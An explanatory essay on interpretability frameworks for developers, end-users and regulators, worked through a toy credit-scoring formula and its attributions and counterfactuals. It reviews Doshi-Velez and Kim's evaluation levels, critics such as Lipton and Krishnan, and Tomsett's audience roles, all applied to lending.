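# Who Needs What from Interpretability: Frameworks for Developers, End-Users and Regulators, and Their Use in Lending

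## Interpretability, explanation and the people who ask for them

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a particular person can understand and use what a model does. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past examples and uses to turn facts about a case into a prediction. Some rules are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain thousands of branching steps or millions of numbers. Even the engineers who built one of these larger models may struggle to explain why it produced a given output.

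Lending is a good setting for studying the problem because many people have a stake in a single model output. When a bank turns someone down because of that output, the person wants a reason, the bank's staff have to defend it, and a public authority may later inspect the model. Such models are also spreading. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms, vendors and regulators worldwide for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 54% of the financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling.

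Researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) found that some researchers treat interpretability as the precondition for explanation, some hold the reverse, and others use the two words as synonyms. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) draws a more practical distinction. An explanation is information that a system provides about why it produced an output, while interpretability depends on what the recipient gains from that information and can do with it. On this view, nobody can judge interpretability by looking at the model alone, since a printout that is clear to a statistician may be useless to the person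 whose loan it concerns.

### A lending model that anyone can read

To train a credit model, a developer collects records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and chooses the general form of a rule for predicting repayment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers in the rule until its predictions fit the records as closely as possible. The lender applies this trained model to people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

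Take an invented lender whose trained model has three inputs:

Score = 500 + 2 × income − 1.5 × card utilisation + 20 × years of clean credit history

Income is in thousands of dollars a year. Card utilisation is the percentage of an applicant's credit-card limit that they have borrowed, and a clean year is one without a missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more.

This model is inherently interpretable because a person can read its structure directly and work out any score by hand. The weights also give a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. Each extra thousand dollars of income adds 2 points, each extra percentage point of utilisation takes away 1.5, and each clean year adds 20. History has the largest weight, but a year is a much bigger unit than a percentage point, so comparing the weights takes some care. Going from an empty card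 to a full one takes away 150 points, as many as seven and a half clean years add.

### Explaining one refusal

An applicant earns $40,000, uses 80% of her card limit and has had a clean credit record for the past five years. Her score is 500 + 80 − 120 + 100 = 560, and the lender refuses her. The weights are the same for everybody, so on their own they do not show where she lost points. She needs a local explanation, which is an account of why the model gave one particular output.

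One common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, measured from a baseline. A natural baseline is the average applicant, who earns $50,000, uses 40% of the card limit, has had a clean credit record for six years and scores 660. The attribution divides the 100-point difference between this score and the actual applicant's score among the inputs.

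| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference × weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 40 | 50 | −10 × 2 | −20 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 80 | 40 | 40 × −1.5 | −60 |
| Clean history (years) | 5 | 6 | −1 × 20 | −20 |
| Score | 560 | 660 | | −100 |

Utilisation accounts for most of the gap, but the split depends on whom she is compared with. If that person also earns $40,000, income's share drops to zero, although nothing about her or the model has changed. Zhong therefore asks analysts who use SHAP, a common attribution method, to record the reference population along with the result.

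A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The applicant is 40 points short. The lender would have approved her if her utilisation had been about 53% instead of 80%, with everything else the same. An income of $60,000 would also have been enough, as would two more clean years. Paying down a card may take some months, but people can rarely get a 50% pay rise. The formula doesn't include which changes are realistic, so someone has to supply that knowledge. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, did this for a set of home-equity borrowers by adding constraints from lending practice to the search for counterfactuals. Their method found suggestions for 99% of the people in their test data.

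Readers can easily mistake an attribution for a counterfactual. Our applicant might conclude from the −20 beside income that an average salary would have got her the loan, when it would have raised her score only to 580. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, describe a more basic mistake, in which a person sees that an input counted against her and infers that she should increase it. Increasing card utilisation, for example, would lower the score further. They interviewed nine people about a model trained on home-equity credit data. Participants generally understood the information an explanation contained, but when they wanted information it lacked, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Nine people is a small sample, but the table above shows how easy such mistakes are to make.

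### Models with no readable formula

Real lenders may use models that nobody can write out in this way, and length is only one reason. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation subtracts 1.5 points for everyone, at every level. A more flexible model could learn that utilisation hardly matters below 30% and matters a great deal above 70%, but only for people with short credit histories. Utilisation would then have no single weight that anyone could quote. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with US banks, links the better predictions of machine learning to nonlinear, context-dependent patterns of this kind.

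Jung and Bracke (2019) illustrated such a pattern on a blog for Bank of England staff. They used data on 6 million UK mortgages to model default, and plotted each borrower's predicted risk against the mortgage's interest rate. A simple linear model produced a straight line, while the machine-learning model produced a muddle of dots that went up and down. The difference matters most outside the range of the data. One can extend the straight line to predict the risk at an interest rate of 10%, but the only way to find out how the machine-learning model behaves there is to test it.

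A random forest is built from decision trees, each a series of if–then questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. The algorithm grows many trees on different samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Davis and colleagues point out that each tree's conditions remain legible, but nobody can make sense of all the conditions combined. Such a model is usually called a black box, because people can see the inputs and the output but cannot fully explain what connects them.

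Lenders accept this for the sake of accuracy. On the home-equity data, Davis and colleagues found that a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, classified 74.75% of cases correctly, while rules short enough to read reached 70% to 72%. That gap of three to five points is modest, but it affects many people across a large loan book. FinRegLab cites its own earlier simulations, in which machine-learning models raised approval rates by as much as 4%.

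Anyone who wants a black box explained has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the working paper behind the mortgage example, uses a method that changes the inputs and records what happens to the outputs without looking inside the model. For the refused applicant, this would mean entering her details again with utilisation at 40% and seeing how much the score changes. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, work similarly. LIME fits a small, readable model to the black box's outputs for cases close to the applicant's, and SHAP averages the effect of each input over many combinations of the others.

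The applicant could check the table above by hand because it follows from the formula. A post-hoc attribution has no readable formula behind it, so the applicant cannot check it this way. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) includes a warning that such an explanation may not reflect the true grounds for the prediction. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), an article by staff of the Financial Conduct Authority (the FCA, a UK financial regulator) and the Bank of England, says that such methods may give only an indication of what happens inside the model, which may not be enough for consumers, firms or regulators.

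### Four people and one refusal

Four people have reason to ask about the applicant's 560, and they ask different things.

The developer built the model and has to keep it working, so to her the refusal is mainly a possible sign of a problem with the model. She wants to know whether the penalty for high utilisation reflects how people really repay or is an accident of the training records, and whether the scores would still make sense if next year's applicants looked different from last year's. She can inspect the data and the code whenever she likes, so she seldom lacks information, and with a black box she may have far too much of it.

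The loan officer deals with the applicant in person and wants to know whether to rely on this score for this customer. Suppose the applicant mentions that she started a new job last week at $60,000, while the file still shows $40,000. If the officer knows that each thousand dollars adds 2 points, he can see that the correct income would raise her score from 560 to exactly 600. With only the score, he couldn't tell whether the new job matters. Davis and colleagues also suggest finding similar past borrowers, so that the officer has real cases to compare.

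The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, what she could change, and perhaps whether the decision was fair. The FCA article assumes that even a sophisticated borrower would prefer a short summary of what drove her own case to a full account of a complex system. This is reasonable, but the article offers no data to support it. Her interests can also conflict with the lender's. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. For example, our applicant could pay off her card with a personal loan. The formula counts only card debt, so her score would rise even though she owed as much as before.

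The supervisor, a public authority that inspects lenders, has little interest in a single refusal except as one of thousands. Its staff want to know whether the lender tested the model properly, who is responsible for it, and how it would behave in a bad year. Davis and colleagues therefore proposed a stress test for regulators, which runs the model on extreme scenarios. In a crude version using the invented formula, cutting every income by a tenth lowers the average applicant's score by 10 points, from 660 to 650, which is still a pass. Someone on the same salary who had scored 605 would now fail.

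The groups differ in how much explainability concerns them. Garvey and colleagues found that 78% of regulators rated it as critical or important to their objectives, whereas only 37% of firms were concerned about opaque models as an operational risk. But people who ask different questions can still be well served by the same answer. The one-line formula could tell the developer, the loan officer, the applicant and the supervisor much of what they need, if the lender's model were that simple and the lender were willing to show it. People can also ask for one kind of explanation and do better with another, or misread the one they asked for. It is therefore an open question whether the four need different things, such as a global view for the developer and the supervisor, an attribution for the loan officer and a counterfactual for the applicant, and how anyone would know.

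## Doshi-Velez and Kim: why interpretability is needed and how to test it

By early 2017, Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years on interpretability in machine learning, but researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a method made anything clearer to anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out to provide one. They had noticed that some researchers would try a system on a practical problem and, if it proved useful, conclude that it must somehow be interpretable. Others would declare a family of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then look for the most accurate model in it.

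Both habits relied on what Doshi-Velez and Kim called "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this reasonable as a first test, since people are the right judges, but it cannot settle whether a rule list is clearer than a short formula, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same thing. In *Why Interpretability*, a workshop talk that preceded the paper, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions". Everyone would accept that demand, but they can't act on it until someone decides whether "good" means, say, high average accuracy or few missed cases.

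Doshi-Velez and Kim start from a dictionary entry and define interpretability as the ability to explain, but they don't specify what counts as an explanation. They admit that no formal definition of explanation exists, and propose experiments to find out which explanations help which people with which tasks.

### What the formal problem leaves out

People mostly want interpretability so they can check whether a model is fair, safe, reliable or respectful of privacy. Researchers have precisely defined some of these aims, including versions of fairness and privacy, and can work on them directly without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify the aim, a problem they call incompleteness.

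In lending, the gap arises during training because the algorithm looks only for the weights that best predict repayment. Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, point out that a lender also wants to avoid discriminating by race or neighbourhood, which training usually ignores. Suppose the invented lender adds postcode to its three inputs, and the algorithm takes 30 points off everyone in one district. The model's accuracy on past records may well improve. The accuracy figure would not reveal the new penalty, but anyone who read the weights would see it.

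Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, an estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. Similarly, a lender with records of only 500 borrowers can calculate a margin of error for each weight and narrow it by collecting more records. Even ten million records would not remove the postcode penalty, because the training goal left out neighbourhoods.

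Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete. Fair loan approval is one of their own examples, but the other lending examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | What nobody can write down in full | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | What counts as knowledge | An economist studies a model to learn why people default |
| Safety | Every case in which the system could fail | The model approves a huge loan for a combination of inputs that nobody tested |
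| Ethics | What fairness requires, and every bias that might arise | Postcode stands in for race |
| Mismatched objectives | The real goal behind a convenient substitute | Training rewards predicting missed payments, but the lender wants customers who can afford their loans |
| Trade-offs between objectives | How much of one aim to give up for another | More personal data improves the predictions and reduces privacy |

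Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reached nearly the same idea a year earlier. He traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises and the real-world consequences of mistakes. In one of his examples, from credit scoring, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. If our refused applicant owes $8,000 on a $10,000 limit, a new limit of $16,000 would cut her utilisation from 80% to 50% and raise her score from 560 to 605. The lender would then approve her even though her total debt had not changed, as with the personal loan in the previous section. A model can predict well on old records and still have this weakness, which is much easier to spot in a formula than in a black box.

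Doshi-Velez and Kim also name two cases in which nobody needs an explanation. In one, bad results have no significant consequences. In the other, people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in practice that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Credit scoring doesn't fit the first case, since someone can lose a home because of a refusal. A lender with decades of repayment data might argue that it fits the second, but those data would show only that the scores predict repayment, not that they are fair or hard to game.

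### Three levels of evaluation

If people want explanations for a purpose, researchers can test whether the explanations serve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests into three levels, which differ in how close they come to real use and how much they cost.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For the loan officer, a researcher could recruit officers at a bank, give them applications with the model's scores, and show half of them explanations as well. Some files would contain mistakes, such as an out-of-date salary. If the officers with explanations catch more of the mistakes, the explanations help with the job. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with an explanation from another person. An attribution might help officers more than no explanation but less than two sentences from an experienced colleague.

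Such an experiment would need a different design for each of the other people who asked about the refusal. A researcher could check whether refused applicants qualify sooner after receiving a counterfactual than after receiving a list of reasons, or plant a fault in the model and check whether a supervisor's staff or the lender's developers find it. These studies give the strongest evidence because they measure the outcome people care about. They are also slow and expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept studies in which experts do only part of the task.

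Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments, and the invented scoring formula can illustrate all three.

- In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations of the same refusal, perhaps an attribution and a counterfactual, and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and a set of inputs, and have to predict the model's output. For someone who earns $70,000, uses 60% of the card limit and has four clean years, the score is 500 + 140 − 90 + 80 = 630, so the right answer is "approved". Whether that person would really repay is irrelevant, because the experiment tests understanding of the model.
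- In counterfactual simulation, participants see the output too and have to say what would change it. Someone with an income of $30,000, utilisation of 70% and six clean years scores 575. "Cut utilisation to 50%" is a correct answer, since it gives 605. "Cut it to 60%" is wrong, since it gives only 590.

The last two experiments have right and wrong answers, while the forced choice measures only a preference. All three leave out much of the real situation; a volunteer predicting scores on a screen, for example, has no customer waiting and no money at stake.

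Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human participants. The researcher picks a measurable property as a proxy for clarity, such as the number of inputs in a model, and tries to improve it. For example, if earlier experiments had shown that most people can use a scorecard with up to five inputs, a researcher could write a program to find the most accurate five-input scorecard without recruiting anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate when someone has already validated the type of model with people. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. The risk is that the proxy measures the wrong thing, since a loan applicant may find five obscure financial ratios more confusing than ten plain facts.

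Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted the levels to inform one another. Results from real tasks should guide the design of the simplified ones, and the use of a proxy should be justified by how well it predicts people's performance.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Running a full experiment for every explanation method in every setting would take too long. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One row might be a loan officer checking a refusal, and one column might be short rule lists. They also suggested public collections of test problems to help fill the table, including a set of loan discrimination cases in which a system must help a lawyer reach a decision.

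Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest then looking for patterns in the cells with matrix factorisation, a statistical technique that online shops use to recommend products. It gives each task and each method a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives values close to the known cells. Suppose the loan officer's task gets 0.9 and 0.1, and rule lists get 0.8 and 0.3. The predicted performance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, even if nobody has tried rule lists on that task. The numbers have no labels, so researchers would have to examine which tasks resemble each other and work out why.

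Ten tasks and ten methods would already require a hundred experiments with real users. To make a start, the authors guessed what the hidden factors might be, so that others could test the guesses with cheaper human-grounded studies. They proposed four factors for tasks:

- **Global or local.** Someone looking for bias needs a global explanation, whereas someone who has to justify a particular loan refusal needs a local one.
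- **Area and severity of incompleteness.** The gap may lie in the inputs, the costs, the model's structure or somewhere else, and it may be small or large. A supervisor with ten specific scenarios to check has a smaller gap than one who wants to know whether the model is prudent.
- **Time.** A loan officer with a customer at the desk may have a minute, while an investigator looking into discrimination may have days.
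- **User expertise.** Experience affects how people group information and how much detail they expect.

The method-related factors concern cognitive chunks, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for the basic units of an explanation. A chunk might be a raw input such as income, a broader idea such as financial strain, or a whole past borrower used as a comparison. Both the number of chunks and their form matter, since one past borrower carries many facts. Structure can make the chunks easier to process. For example, an explanation could first define a "stretched" borrower as someone with utilisation above 70% and fewer than three clean years, and then use that word in its rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask whether people cope better when chunks combine in simple ways, such as when more income always helps, and how well people understand statements of uncertainty. They did not test any of these ideas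 in the paper.

### Where the audience comes in

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish audiences mainly by their task, and then by their expertise, rather than dividing them into developers, end-users and regulators. They suggest that experts in a field may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care more narrowly about whether decisions are ethical. They also say that decision-makers, scientists, compliance and safety engineers, data scientists and machine-learning researchers have different background knowledge and ways of communicating.

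All of these people use, build or check models as part of their work. The list leaves out the person a decision is about, even though the paper uses a rejected loan application as its example of a case that calls for a local explanation. The framework can still cover the applicant, as someone with little expertise whose task is to understand or challenge a refusal, but only if a researcher thinks of that task. Later authors made this step explicit by sorting audiences by role.

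Starting from tasks has an advantage, though, because the same person can need different explanations for different tasks. A loan officer needs local explanations to check one file and global ones to review a year of refusals, even though their role and expertise stay the same.

### Explanation as one check among several

Doshi-Velez and Kim returned to what interpretability means and when people need it in a tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), and in a 2018 book chapter on evaluation and generalisation, which kept a taxonomy of evaluation and recommendations for researchers. Their approach changed more in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021), which started from accountability, meaning the ability to find out whether a system behaves as promised, and treated interpretability as only part of how to achieve it.

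Some of the methods in the 2021 article help people understand a system. A developer can publish the data, training process or code, build an inherently interpretable model, or inspect a finished model with post-hoc methods. Other methods don't require anyone to understand the system. A lender can measure its model's results before and after launch, which may reveal many small disparities in loan decisions that someone reading individual explanations would miss. Developers can also build in a guarantee, for instance that a higher income will always raise a credit score if everything else stays the same. The invented formula already has this property because its weight for income is positive, but a black box may lack it unless its developers enforce it.

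Monitoring covers only what someone has decided to measure, so it may miss a group of customers nobody thought to count. Guarantees may not hold if their assumptions are wrong, and requiring a model to meet them may make its predictions worse. Explanations have an advantage over both because they can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

When a problem is incomplete because an aim such as fairness has not been defined, Kim and Doshi-Velez regard defining it as a moral decision for the public and its representatives, not technologists. In lending, this means a developer can measure the gap in approval rates between two groups but has no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

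### One word for several ideas

Lipton's main objection to the field was that researchers used "interpretability" for several different ideas without distinguishing them. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which provides other useful information about it. He divided transparency into three parts. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense individually. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution.

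A model can have one of these properties without another. The three-input formula is simulatable and decomposable, but a formula of the same mathematical form with 2,000 inputs would be too long to simulate. Lipton therefore denied that linear formulas or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and noted that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree. Even a short formula can mislead. Lipton observed that the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

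His remedy was that anyone who claims interpretability should say which definition they mean and show evidence for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments partly do this, because a forward-simulation score has a precise meaning however "interpretability" is defined. But it measures something close to simulatability. An applicant may know how to qualify next year without being able to predict any of the model's scores, and a developer who can predict them all may still not notice that the training data are out of date. Doshi-Velez and Kim's single definition covers all of these abilities, so readers have to check each experiment to see which one it tested.

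Krishnan (2020) made a more radical criticism in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that because interpretability has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can judge whether a given technical feature captures it. There is also confusion about what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri's summary of the same title (2021) quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing, which may be true but gives no reason for the answer.

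In the lending example, the table in the previous section attributes 60 of the applicant's missing 100 points to card utilisation. This correctly describes how the formula produced her score, but it doesn't show that a penalty of 1.5 points per percentage point is justified. She could predict the formula's output perfectly in a forward simulation test and still not know whether the lender treated her reasonably. An application-grounded study could test whether people can tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, but someone would first have to decide which refusals are justified.

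### Means and ends

Krishnan also argued that interpretability is usually a means to an end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that people should discuss the end instead. Treating the black box as the problem makes them overlook solutions that involve no explanation. If a lender approves 70% of applicants in one group and 55% in another group with the same repayment record, an auditor can find the disparity by counting. Grote takes a related view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he considers opacity a problem to the extent that it interferes with particular purposes, such as making sure that a model works for new patients.

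Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, replied that Krishnan's conclusion was "too quick". They wrote that understanding may have value in itself, and that even if it doesn't, interpretability may be useful for many purposes at once, as money is in daily life. The comparison fits well with incompleteness. A lender that knows exactly what it wants to check can usually measure it, so the case for understanding the model is strongest when the lender doesn't know what might be wrong.

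The two sides are closer on this point than Krishnan's title suggests. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already said in 2017 that people can do without explanations once they have formalised an aim, and that explanations are only one way of making gaps visible. Krishnan conceded that the argument was not a decisive case for abandoning the concept. They still disagree about how often people can state their aims fully enough to measure them. A supervisor checking approval rates often can, but an applicant who suspects that something went wrong with her file, and can't say what, is in a much weaker position without an explanation.

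### Explanations that only look right

People may also accept an explanation that has little to do with the model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers had relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They cited Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper as an earlier plea for rigour, and their evidence also shows which of its proposed tests deserve more trust.

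Their main example was the saliency map, a kind of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Kim and others replaced the learned numbers in image models with random ones, which erased everything the models had learned. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the model at all. People had found the maps convincing because people notice outlines in pictures anyway.

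A credit attribution could mislead in the same way. "High card debt and low income" sounds like a sensible reason for refusing almost anyone, whether or not the lender's model used those inputs. In a forced choice, participants might well prefer this explanation to a strange but accurate one. Forward simulation is less likely to favor a false explanation, since people who rely on one will tend to predict the wrong outputs. Leavitt and Morcos describe two forward simulation studies of saliency maps. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images, and in the other they helped only slightly.

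Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended that researchers state in advance what result would count against a method. In lending, a researcher might predict that officers who see attributions will anticipate more of the model's decisions than either officers who see only the score or officers who see attributions from a model with scrambled weights. If the scrambled version works just as well, the attributions conveyed nothing about the real model.

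Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged developers to design interpretable models from the start, arguing that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. Doshi-Velez and Kim had been neutral on this, and wanted tests that would judge an explanation's quality whether it was the model itself or a post-hoc account. Rudin's approach removes the worry that the explanation and the model might disagree. Researchers would still have to test whether a particular applicant or loan officer can use the model, since Lipton's argument implies that even a simple type of model can grow too large to follow.

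### How many researchers test with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim ended by advising researchers to match the evidence in a paper to its claim. A claim to help loan officers, for example, calls for a study with loan officers or at least a closely related task. They also advised researchers to describe their work in shared terms, stating how the problem is incomplete, at which level they evaluated the method, and which task and method factors are involved.

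Four years later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still saw a wide gap between the narrow technical objectives that researchers optimised and the broad, often vague uses that they claimed for their methods. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how often researchers test with people. They searched the academic database Scopus and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human testing. The team read these papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some kind of human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

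That figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, so they missed any human study whose title or abstract didn't contain their search terms. Their published search paired words such as "human" and "user" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "interview" and a few others, but not with "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The team acknowledged that the search was imprecise, and calculated that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But an earlier review they cite, by Meike Nauta and others, examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. The true share could therefore be many times 0.7%, although human testing is in the minority in both counts.

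A paper without human participants can still follow the 2017 advice, which allows functionally-grounded work. The advice assumes, though, that earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy is a good one. When few researchers run such studies, those who rely on proxies have little evidence that their proxies are good. Some of the 109 papers without a human evaluation explicitly justified leaving it out on the grounds that their method was explainable by design.

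The studies that did involve people were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many evaluations asked little more than whether participants found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, which is the least informative kind of forced choice. Many researchers recruited students instead of the intended users, and many did not report their participants' expertise, workplace or education. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a successful method would help a developer, a loan officer or an applicant.

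## Sorting audiences by role and expertise

Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of audiences left out borrowers who are refused loans. A year later, Tomsett and colleagues tried to account for everyone connected with a machine-learning system, including people who never interact with it, and to work out what each would want to understand. Other researchers have also sorted people into categories, usually by role or expertise, and inferred their needs from the category.

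### What the system provides and what the person gains

Tomsett and colleagues define three terms that other researchers often mix up. Explainability is how far a system can clarify the causes of its outputs. Transparency is how much information it provides about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability, as before, depends on what a particular person can gain from both.

A lender could offer transparency without much explainability by publishing its scoring formula but never explaining individual decisions. It could also use a black-box model and send every applicant an attribution, which would explain the outputs without revealing the model's workings.

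The "system" in these definitions includes the training data, the interface and the documentation as well as the model, so a lender might improve interpretability for its loan officers just by rewriting the manual. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* uses the terms in nearly the opposite way, making explainability depend on the audience and describing interpretability as a passive characteristic of the model.

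### Six roles

Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles and say which of the two system properties matters to each.

| Role | Who they are | What they want | What helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | People who build or own the system | To improve its accuracy, efficiency, fairness or safety | Explainability and transparency |
| Operators | People who enter the inputs and receive the outputs | To enter the right data and ask the right question | Explainability, plus transparency if they need it to make good queries |
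| Executors | People who make decisions informed by the outputs | To make good decisions | Explainability |
| Decision-subjects | People whom the decisions affect | To know the reason, and perhaps challenge or change the decision | Explainability, and sometimes transparency |
| Data-subjects | People whose personal data trained the system | To know how the system uses their data | Transparency |
| Examiners | People who audit, test or investigate the system | To check that it is safe and complies with the rules | Explainability and transparency |

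Every system has creators, operators and executors. It has data-subjects only if the training data are personal, and examiners only when someone inspects it. Tomsett and colleagues developed these roles from earlier papers and discussions of many scenarios, and called them a first draft. They reported no interviews or tests with people in the roles, so the last two columns of the table are reasoned guesses.

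### The loan scenario, person by person

In one scenario, a lender uses a machine-learning system to estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting, then refuses the loan or sets its terms. The case of the applicant who scored 560 can illustrate what each role involves.

Suppose the lender bought its formula from a software company. The company and its engineers are both creators, but Tomsett and colleagues distinguish owners, who hold the intellectual property, from implementers, who build the system. The engineers want to improve the predictions, while the company may also want to stop competitors from copying the formula.

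The loan officer is the operator, who enters the applicant's details and receives the score. An explanation can show the officer which of those details are worth checking, such as an out-of-date salary.

Tomsett and colleagues give the executor role to the lender's senior staff, who set the business logic behind the decision. Customer-facing staff like him only communicate the result. In our example, senior staff chose 600 as the pass mark. The refusal therefore depends on both their choice and the creators' choice of weights, which gave her 560 points. With a pass mark of 550 she would have got the loan, although the model and her attribution would be exactly the same. An attribution explains only the score, so an applicant who receives one does not learn why the pass mark is 600.

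Tomsett and colleagues think transparency is unlikely to matter much to executors who don't operate the system themselves. This is doubtful in lending, where someone choosing a pass mark for loan applicants would want to know whether the training records came only from years when few people lost their jobs. The paper's own definition of transparency includes information about training data.

An officer's role also depends on how much discretion he has. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank where loan officers read the system's recommendation and the main risk factors, then follow, modify or override the recommendation. Such an officer would be both operator and executor, despite having the same job title as a colleague who only passes on the result.

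The applicant is the decision-subject, who may want to know how to lower her risk score. Past applicants, and anyone else whose data the lender has obtained, are data-subjects. They don't see the system's outputs, so explanations of those outputs don't help them. If a data-subject has her record deleted, the effect depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model, which scores each applicant using the most similar past cases, would stop using her record immediately. The weights in our formula would stay the same until the lender retrained the model. Tomsett and colleagues point out that data-subjects may want to know what effect deletion would have before they request it.

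The examiners are the staff of the financial regulator and the ombudsman, who handles individual complaints. (The paper's list for this scenario calls them "executors", evidently by mistake.) An examiner who investigates a past decision needs the explanation that applied at the time. If the lender has since retrained its model so that each thousand dollars of income adds 2.2 points instead of 2, an ombudsman who enters the applicant's details today will get 568 and may conclude that the officer made a mistake. To prevent this, the lender has to store its old explanations or keep a working copy of the old model, which Tomsett and colleagues say could be very costly for systems that update continuously.

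### Conflicts between roles

These people's goals can clash, as when the applicant wants a better score and the lender worries about gaming. Honest improvement and gaming are hard to separate because the same advice, such as "Cut your card utilisation to 53%", helps both someone who pays off her debt and someone who moves it to a personal loan. Part of the problem is the choice of inputs. If the formula counted all debt instead of only card debt, moving the debt wouldn't improve the score, and the lender could give this advice with less risk.

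Applicants' interests can also conflict with those of past borrowers. Finding similar past cases, as Davis and colleagues suggest, may help a loan officer, but showing one to an applicant in a small town could reveal a neighbour's finances. Tomsett and colleagues therefore suggest giving each role different access. A lender could withhold case-based explanations from some people, and show the system's internal workings only to its creators to protect intellectual property. Taken literally, the second restriction would also shut out examiners, who need transparency according to the same paper.

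*HADA* (2025), a design for a bank's loan-decision system, includes access rules of this kind. Customers can get explanations in ordinary language and file complaints. Data scientists can retrain and test the model. Audit managers can't change anything, but can see the full path to a decision, including the model version and input values. Experts in credit risk, compliance and data science checked the roles in three workshops, which is good evidence that the division makes sense to a bank's staff but weaker evidence about what customers need.

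Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each role may see, so unless the law intervenes, one party to a conflict between roles makes the rules. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) warn that the likely result is rich detail for developers and auditors, while the people affected often learn enough to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it.

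### Expertise scales and other lists

Some researchers sort people by what they know instead of what they do. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of tools for displaying how large neural networks work, divides people into developers and builders, model users, and non-experts, from most to least knowledgeable about such networks. A "model user" has some technical background and might download a ready-made network and adapt it. A loan officer who relies on a model every day would still be a non-expert, as would the applicant and probably the bank's chief executive.

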